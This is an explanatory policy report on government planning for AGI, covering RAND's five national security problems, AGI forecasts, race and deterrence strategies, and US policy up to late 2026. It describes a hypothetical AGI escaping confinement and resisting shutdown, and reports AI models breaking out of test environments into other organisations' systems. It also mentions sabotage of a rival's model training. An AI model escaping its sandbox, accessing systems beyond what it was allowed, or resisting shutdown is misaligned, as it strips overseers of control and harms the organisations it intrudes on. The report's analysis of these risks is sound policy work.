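# How governments should plan for artificial general intelligence that transforms the economy and the military balance

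## What it means to plan for AGI as a transformation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and some governments and researchers expect it to change economies and armed forces as deeply as the Industrial Revolution or nuclear weapons did. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) treated the pace of progress as uncertain, but argued that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences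 profound enough, for the US national security community to plan for it.

On the day of the announcement, one company would control an AI workforce able to search the world's software for weaknesses, whether to repair or exploit them. Officials would have to decide who may use the model, and on what legal authority. They would have to do so before anyone had lost a job, any army had changed its equipment, or economic statistics showed any change.

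### Capability and effect

The terms AGI and superintelligence both refer to what a system can do. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain, although the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since September 2026. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on society, which is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of the system's design or test scores.

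An AI system can be capable of transforming the economy or the military balance years before it does so. Mitre's million programmers might exist in a data centre long before hospitals, tax offices and armies had bought the system, connected it to their records and changed their rules about who signs off on a decision. The spread of a technology from invention into everyday use is called diffusion. Mitre, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, told the senators that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

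The transformation can also come before AGI. A system that still can't do things any office worker can, such as learn from last week's mistakes, might find software flaws so cheaply that it changes how states attack one another. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries regardless of exactly when companies cross the threshold to AGI, a threshold they say may be "unknowable". A government that waited for someone to certify AGI could therefore miss the transformation.

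Experts disagree about how closely AI's capabilities and its effects are linked. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some experts expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others are sceptical. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, to find where their views differ. The survey can help identify those differences, but a sample of eighteen is too small to resolve them.

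Governments may plan better with a list of specific capabilities than with a single threshold, because officials can watch for each capability separately. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether systems can automate much of research and development, work autonomously over long periods, or shape military outcomes.

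### Incremental and transformative planning

Incremental planning means adjusting existing programmes as effects appear. For example, a labour ministry that sees unemployment rise among translators might extend its retraining scheme to them, check whether it works, and try something else if it does not. The advantages of this method are that officials spend money on harms they can measure and can reverse their mistakes cheaply.

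Planning for AGI as a transformation means preparing institutions before its effects arrive, because those effects may come faster than a legislature can pass laws. An economy that grows 2% a year, a familiar rate for a rich country, doubles in about 35 years. At 20% a year, it doubles in just under four. Suppose a tax reform takes three years from first draft to first payment. At 2% growth, the economy is 6% larger when the reform takes effect, and the drafters' assumptions probably still hold. At 20%, it is 73% larger, and much of the income they meant to tax may have moved to different firms and people. The 20% rate is only an illustration, and economists disagree about whether AGI could produce anything like it.

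An essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary* makes a parallel argument about security. It holds that there was time to adapt strategy to nuclear weapons but AGI will not allow as much, so the United States and its rivals may need to build parts of a new security architecture before AGI arrives. The argument is much weaker if AGI spreads slowly.

Governments can start preparing without new laws. Mitre proposed that the government first learn what the technology can do, since private companies are developing it, then let military operators experiment with it using adequate computing power, and write contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which rehearse such events. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign of progress toward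 transformative AI, and work out its implications under a simulated National Security Advisor.

Early action can also go wrong. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports both this argument and his warning of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards. Mitre and Predd think the greater risk is assuming that AGI will not come, which would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when it did. Their reasoning is persuasive for exercises and contingency plans, which cost little if AGI never arrives, but weaker for expensive commitments such as a new tax system,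 where a wrong guess would itself do harm.

### RAND's five national security problems

Mitre gave the senators five problems as a rubric for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

The first is the *wonder weapon*, a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. The example covers only cyberspace, so a nuclear-armed victim would still have its missiles. It is much harder to say whether AGI could neutralise those too.

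*Systemic shifts* would move power between states without depending on any single weapon. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it could change who has the advantage in the contests that military planning depends on: hiding versus finding, precise weapons versus massed ones, and central versus decentralised command. A navy whose deterrent depends on hidden submarines, for example, would be in trouble if cheap analysis of sensor data made the sea easy to search. The benefits go to whoever adopts the technology best, so a government could put all its resources into reaching AGI first and still fall behind a rival whose army had learned to use slightly older models well.

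Under *empowered nonexperts*, Mitre pictured AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur the specific steps for making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. He conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is far from building one. But progress in related fields is lowering the practical barriers, and AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks on their own, may do part of the work.

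*Artificial entities* are AI systems with enough autonomy to count as independent actors in world affairs. Mitre imagined an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and operates across cyberspace. If it behaved in ways its designers didn't intend, it could cause harm that no one had ordered. In the extreme case, it would have an incentive to resist shutdown, because it couldn't achieve its objective once switched off.

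*Instability* could come before AGI exists. States and companies racing for dominance might set off the conflict they hope to deter, and what rivals believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. If a government thinks a rival is about to gain a lead it can't counter, it may consider a preventive attack before it becomes much weaker, even if the supposed lead rests on a laboratory's exaggerated claims.

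NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records a warning from Mitre that progress on one of these problems can unintentionally worsen another. If the United States started a secret crash programme to obtain a wonder weapon before China did, success would remove the danger of a Chinese first strike. But Chinese officials would see a rival building in secret and would have reason to accelerate their own programme or act while they still could. Haste would also leave American engineers less time to check that the system stayed under control, and theft of the finished model could put it in the hands of nonexperts.

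A milder conflict of this kind already exists. When the US company OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it tightened the limits on cybersecurity help to keep attackers from using them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged these limits also restrict some legitimate research into vulnerabilities. Rules meant to stop unskilled attackers can therefore also hinder the people who repair the software that a first cyber strike would exploit.

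### Where AI stands in late 2026

OpenAI grades its models by risk, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry. It is also the first model the company has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Infobae reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

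On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks a week later, all the main ones successful, but that the institute had not yet recognised the proof. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step; Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Only a year earlier, the median expert in a survey by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal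 Expert AI Panel*, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

AI is less reliable at ordinary office work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and around nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and 80% is a demanding standard for work that a person will check anyway. His explanation still accounts for much of the contrast. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, most clearly formal proofs, but much of the work of a ministry or company can't be marked that way.

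### How far forecasts of AGI diverge

Forecasts of AGI's arrival published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. The earliest dates include those in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The latest come from a panel of experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts by the definitions they use.

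| Forecast | What would have to exist | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same group | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
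| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 (Lee) | No definition | 2027 | None given |
| Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, November 2026 (Inc. Russia) | "AGI", with no definition reported | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 (Free Press Journal) | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None reported |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute; definition from Lee) | AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050; superforecasters 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

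Definitions explain part of this spread. Hassabis would like a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 to derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. An AI could do most office work without passing that test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus too strict because it includes robotics, which lags, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. But forecasts differ even when the definitions are similar. Cost aside, the AI Futures Project's definition of expert-beating AI is at least as demanding as the expert panel's definition of AGI, yet the AI Futures Project still gives such AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

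The dates of the forecasts matter too. The panel answered in the spring. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, and the most bullish of them put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They revised their timelines in November, mainly because of METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence for that estimate. A forecast that moves this far in three months on one report is a poor basis for a fixed timetable.

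Company leaders have their own motives when they forecast AGI. Hassabis said in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously. Still, optimistic forecasts have recently been the more accurate ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But 18 months is too short a period to show much about how AI will progress on the last and most difficult parts of human work.

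A government cannot responsibly plan around a single arrival date for AGI. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* likewise urges governments to prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

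### Five strategies and the questions that divide them

There is sharp disagreement about what such preparation should involve. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to unite the sides around two prerequisites: that humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and that relations among competing powers stay stable enough to make this possible. The debate includes five strategies. The first is to reach AGI before rivals do and use the lead to protect the country and its allies. The second is to deter any state from monopolising AGI and build the resilience to withstand the transition. The resilience part resembles the "AGI Rideout" that Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The third is to seek an agreement with other states to slow frontier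 development until people can control the results. The fourth assumes that AI will spread through society over decades, and adapts existing institutions as it does. The fifth is to prepare for many futures at once by taking the steps that are worthwhile in all of them and agreeing in advance which observable events will trigger the rest.

Supporters of these strategies disagree on three factual questions. The first is how large and fast the economic change would be, and whether gradual adjustment could keep up. The second is whether AGI would give one state military dominance even over nuclear-armed rivals, as a race strategy requires. The third is whether a government would know in time that the change was under way and have the power to act.

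## The case for getting there first

The best-known versions of the race strategy, the first of the five, are American and name China as the rival. They rest on four premises:

1. *AGI is near*, so what a government does now affects who builds it first. This is a factual claim.
2. *Its benefits compound*, because AI that can do AI research speeds up the making of its successors. This is also factual.
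3. *The leader can turn its lead into lasting economic and military power*, even against a nuclear-armed rival. This is factual and heavily disputed.
4. *A hostile state would use that power worse.* This combines a prediction about how a government would behave with a value judgement about which world is better.

A small calculation illustrates the second premise. Suppose one country is six months ahead and AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year. The leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI takes over AI research and capability starts doubling every month, the same six months amounts to six doublings, a factor of 64. But the follower is still only six months behind, and if it stays on the same path, it will reach the leader's present level in that time. The lead therefore matters in the long run only if the leader can use those six months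 to gain something permanent, which is the third premise.

Supporters defend the fourth premise by pointing to China's record. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, cites AI surveillance of Chinese citizens and the Volt Typhoon cyberattacks. These are good reasons to fear a Chinese lead. They are weaker evidence of how the United States would behave with the same power, and the government of Brazil or Indonesia might not want either country to have it.

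The conclusion also needs a fifth premise, which supporters often leave unstated. Racing must make the country more likely to get there first *with a system it can control*. Much of the criticism of the strategy concerns this premise.

### From an essay to a national programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated from the previous few years of AI progress and judged AGI plausible by 2027, with an intelligence explosion soon after. He also expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he did not think it would leave such a technology to start-ups. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, recounts his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and his call for a trillion-dollar build-out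 of computing and energy. Shortly after publishing the essay, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he profits if others act on his forecast.

Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead partly for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead can stop when a model misbehaves without being overtaken, which is much riskier with a lead of two months. This is the most persuasive form of the race argument, because the lead serves to give the country time to get control right.

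In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI first among its recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. It did not ask for the government to own the AI laboratories.

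In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, published *Memos to the President*, a plan for the incoming administration. The think tank recommended several "moonshots" at once, arguing that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that more than one attempt would be affordable. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, where permits would come quickly and the government would have direct access to the results. A six-month steering committee would report to the president. It was modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists drove the creation of radar and the atomic bomb.

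The Project had mixed evidence that China was racing too. It found the United States ahead in models, chips and money, with almost nine times China's private AI investment in 2023, but judged China better organised to pursue AGI. It named two Beijing institutes pursuing it, but no American national programme. It also defined AGI more loosely than this report does, borrowing a scale of AGI "levels" and expecting the next level in 2025.

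### What the strategy asks a government to do

Electricity is one of the first constraints. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 and the United States about 4,439. A company with enough chips may still wait years for a grid connection. The Project proposed a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity investment. American Global Strategies puts more weight on permits, because cloud companies have already committed billions to energy and can't spend the money while projects sit in multi-year queues.

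Governments can use export controls to slow a rival. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. A government with influence over those companies can therefore limit how much compute a rival obtains. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. According to Transformer, it did so partly out of fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

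President Donald Trump's officials still spoke of a race but changed what counted as winning. David Sacks, his first AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If the goal is market share, refusing to sell chips loses customers. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China an incentive to build its own. American Global Strategies goes further, suggesting that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness".

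These two races require opposite export policies, and the choice between them depends largely on the first premise. If AGI is two years away, controls that delay China by two years are worth the lost sales, since Chinese substitutes will arrive too late to matter. If it is fifteen years away, the same controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and time to catch up.

US policy has moved towards allowing more AI chip exports, though Congress may reverse this. In May 2025 Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden rule that limited chip exports to much of the world. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. The push followed reports of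 Chinese espionage around Nvidia and allegations that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China despite the existing rules.

Secrecy matters as much as chips. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A single theft could quickly erase a one-year lead that a country had spent a fortune to gain. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers, clear rules for protecting weights and stricter security in university research. It also said the country needed a position on "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, but didn't propose one. Chinese developers are winning users abroad by giving good models away, so an American policy of locking up weights would protect the lead in AGI but make it harder to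 compete for those users.

The strategy also requires armed forces to adopt the technology quickly, because an AI model deters rivals only if the military can use it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 makes AGI part of military planning by law, though this is a modest step compared with the Manhattan Project. It directs the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes assessing how close AGI is, what rivals are doing, and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it.

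### Private firms, a consortium or a state project

Supporters of racing to AGI disagree about who should build it. The Special Competitive Studies Project listed "the nationalization issue" among the matters to clarify, without elaborating.

The cheapest option for the government is to help private companies and let them compete. American firms are already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so investors carry most of the cost, and several laboratories can try different methods. But executives then decide what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on guarding it. American laboratories also race each other, so one that pauses to test a model may lose customers to a domestic rival long before it loses anything to China.

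A public-private consortium would pool the companies' chips and researchers under a joint board that includes government officials. That would end the domestic race, and the companies could use the time saved for testing. But rivals would have to share trade secrets, and a single spy could steal all of their work. Regulators would have to set aside competition law, leaving every customer with one supplier. If the shared method turned out to be wrong, no other American team would be trying a different one.

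In a state-run project, officials would control access, secrecy and the decision to stop. They would also have to fund it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, which is far less than companies now spend on AI infrastructure. The government would have to match that spending or take over hardware that others own. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance, and government salaries are far below what laboratories pay. A state project would also give the president direct control of the most powerful technology of the day, and fewer outsiders could see how it was used. Chinese officials would struggle to see the project as anything but a bid for dominance.

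The choice also affects short-term speed. Moving thousands of people and their computers into a new organisation might take a year or more, so a government that believes AGI is two years away would spend half that time reorganising. The commission's long-term contracts avoid that delay but leave the companies in charge.

### US policy in December 2026

The United States has taken the first of these routes. Three days into his second term, Trump ordered a new AI policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the order's stated aim, to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for less regulation, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government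 purchases of AI, above all by the Pentagon. The day it was released, Trump signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI technology, including chips and models.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that joins the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can help run experiments and learn from the results. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, refers to a "race for global technology dominance", but Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. It doesn't commit the government to building AGI, so the commission's main recommendation remains unfulfilled.

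The administration has also cited the race as a reason to stop American states from writing their own AI rules. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a statute to support the order. Congress is less likely to pass one on the president's terms now that Democrats have won both houses in November's elections.

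By 2026 Washington was adding some security measures to its promotion of the AI industry. A June order deals with AI in cyber defence and sets up classified tests of AI models, according to a machine-written and still unreviewed summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. On 29 September, Trump issued an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new one. It includes no money for AGI and no plan for building it.

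The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

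The promise is voluntary, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it leaves room to turn the measures into law later. The government does not appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

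The accord's deadlines are close. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that the companies had met administration officials and promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They want the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. Until then, there is little evidence of whether the accord has changed anything inside the companies.

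On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. According to Hindustan Times, the Force will examine risks including attacks on energy, finance and water, and its charter also covers whether laboratories should be legally required to report hacks and security breaches. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that it lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

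Authority has meanwhile moved towards the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety now report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence. This matters particularly for a race strategy because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release now answer, at least informally, to an administration that has promised to stay first.

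### Safety margins and provocation

Critics argue that racing makes the first AGI more dangerous, because developers in a close race are more tempted to cut testing. The companies already have trouble containing their models. In July 2026 autonomous systems from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. Nobody has shown that haste caused these failures. But they happened when the only race was commercial, and a national race would add to the pressure.

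A race can also push the rival to hurry or, at worst, to launch a preventive attack, the instability Mitre described. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned into weapons against the United States. An American reader may see this as defence, but a Chinese planner would see a country that intends to get AGI first and is preparing to attack other people's. Transformer reports that a smaller effect has already occurred. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

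Supporters reply that a country that holds back only gives up the lead to others. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers, including those from adversaries. Trump likewise says that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. If China is going to build AGI at full speed whatever the United States does, American caution makes the world no safer and leaves a less trusted government in the lead.

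China's public plans only partly support this reply. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, which aims to spread the use of AI across industry. The latest five-year plan mentions only exploring ways to develop AGI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state AGI project would require. Even the institutes in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo are weak evidence of a parallel race. Zhu Songchun, who heads one of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that scaling up language models leads to AGI and thinks AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

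On the other hand, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. A government can also change its plans in months, and its published plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme. Both sides conclude more than the evidence supports. China did not appear to be running an American-style race to AGI in early 2026, but it could start one. If it did, a United States with a year's lead could spend three months on extra testing and still be well ahead, but the same pause would be a serious risk if the lead were only four months.

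The case for racing assumes that each government's best outcome is to race while the other holds back. If so, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and only an enforceable agreement could stop it. But if both governments think AGI built in a hurry might escape everyone's control, each may prefer to go slowly as long as the other does too. Each would then need to trust the other to keep to the slower pace, and announcing a race destroys that trust.

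How much danger a country should accept depends ultimately on the fourth premise. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance that humans lose control of AGI, whoever builds it, from 5% to 15%. On a scale where a controlled AGI in the country's own hands scores 1 and loss of control scores 0, racing is the better choice only for someone who scores a controlled AGI in the rival's hands below about 0.52. Better evidence could improve these invented probabilities, but the score for the rival's victory is partly a value judgement, so two officials who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race.

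## The case for deterring a monopoly and riding out the transition

A country that leads the race to AGI can still meet disaster, because a rival that expects to lose may attack first. Two strategies try to prevent this without relying on winning the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would instead make the United States hard to cripple or surprise, so that it could get through the transition whoever was ahead. Both respond to the old question in political science of why states go to war over power they have not yet lost.

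### How an expected loss of power can start a war

War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand to something like the settlement a war would end in. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it and can't convincingly promise not to. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power lay behind several causes of war that scholars had treated separately.

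Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting a war, whether now or later. Today each has a 50% chance of winning. One of them is about to acquire AGI, which would raise its chance to 80% and lower the other's to 20%.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 points. If it waits, the rising state could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a later war and will accept no settlement worth less. The declining state can then hope for 30 at most, so it does better to fight now. In general, it prefers to fight when the bargaining power it expects to lose exceeds the total cost of war to both sides:

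(chance of winning now − chance of winning later) × value of the stake > own cost of war + rival's cost of war

Here the loss is 30 and the total cost is 20.

Both states would be better off with a lasting agreement than with a war today. If the rising state permanently guaranteed its rival 45 points, it would keep 55, whereas a war today would leave each with 40. But once the rising state has AGI, it can get 70 by fighting, so its rival has no reason to believe the guarantee. The rising state could give its rival something in advance, but only something it can't take back when it is stronger.

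Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result. If AGI would cut the declining state's chance of winning only to 35%, the loss is 15 points, less than the damage from war, and waiting is better. Waiting is also better if the drop to 20% has only an even chance of happening. Fighting is better only if the state's leaders put that chance above two-thirds.

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. If each side would lose 60 points in a war, the combined loss of 120 would exceed the whole stake, and no shift in power would make war worthwhile. Sabotage might still be worthwhile. Suppose it has a 40% chance of stopping a shift that would lose the attacker 30 points, and a 10% chance of starting the war. Sabotage then reduces the attacker's expected loss from the shift by 12 points and adds an expected loss of 6 from war. Some governments would take that risk, although the gain shrinks if the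 rival can repair the damage in a few months.

### RAND's research on preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked how far this logic applies to AGI. They set out the variables that push leaders towards a preventive attack and worked through three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

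The risk of war depends mostly on what leaders believe. It rises when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rises further when they also expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma in this for anyone who advises governments. He wrote in *Import AI 430* (2025) that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Officials who hear nothing about AGI can't prepare for it, but those whom experts persuade to believe in it may also decide that a rival's project is intolerable. In the example above, a briefing that raises a leader's estimate from 50% to 70% is enough to change the outcome from peace to war.

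RAND's crisis exercises offer some support for this case. In the "Two Moonshots" series of its Day After AGI games, Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Players in a game risk nothing by being aggressive, so the finding is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start a preventive war than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The bargaining model suggests this is because a state that already has AGI knows that the project succeeded and how much it matters, while a state that lags behind has to guess. If the leading state's chance of winning a war is 80% now and will fall to 50% when its rival catches up, it stands to lose the same 30 points, with far less uncertainty. AGI may also let it attack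 with smaller losses. The finding is a problem for supporters of racing, because it implies that the winner of the race is more likely to start a war than the loser.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had called for AGI "moonshots" two months earlier, but the paper he co-wrote argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It says satellites would easily spot a giant facility, and China would not wait for the United States to finish it. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project because the Americans could dominate China if they kept control of the system, and China's survival would be at risk if they lost control.

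The paper calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
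2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
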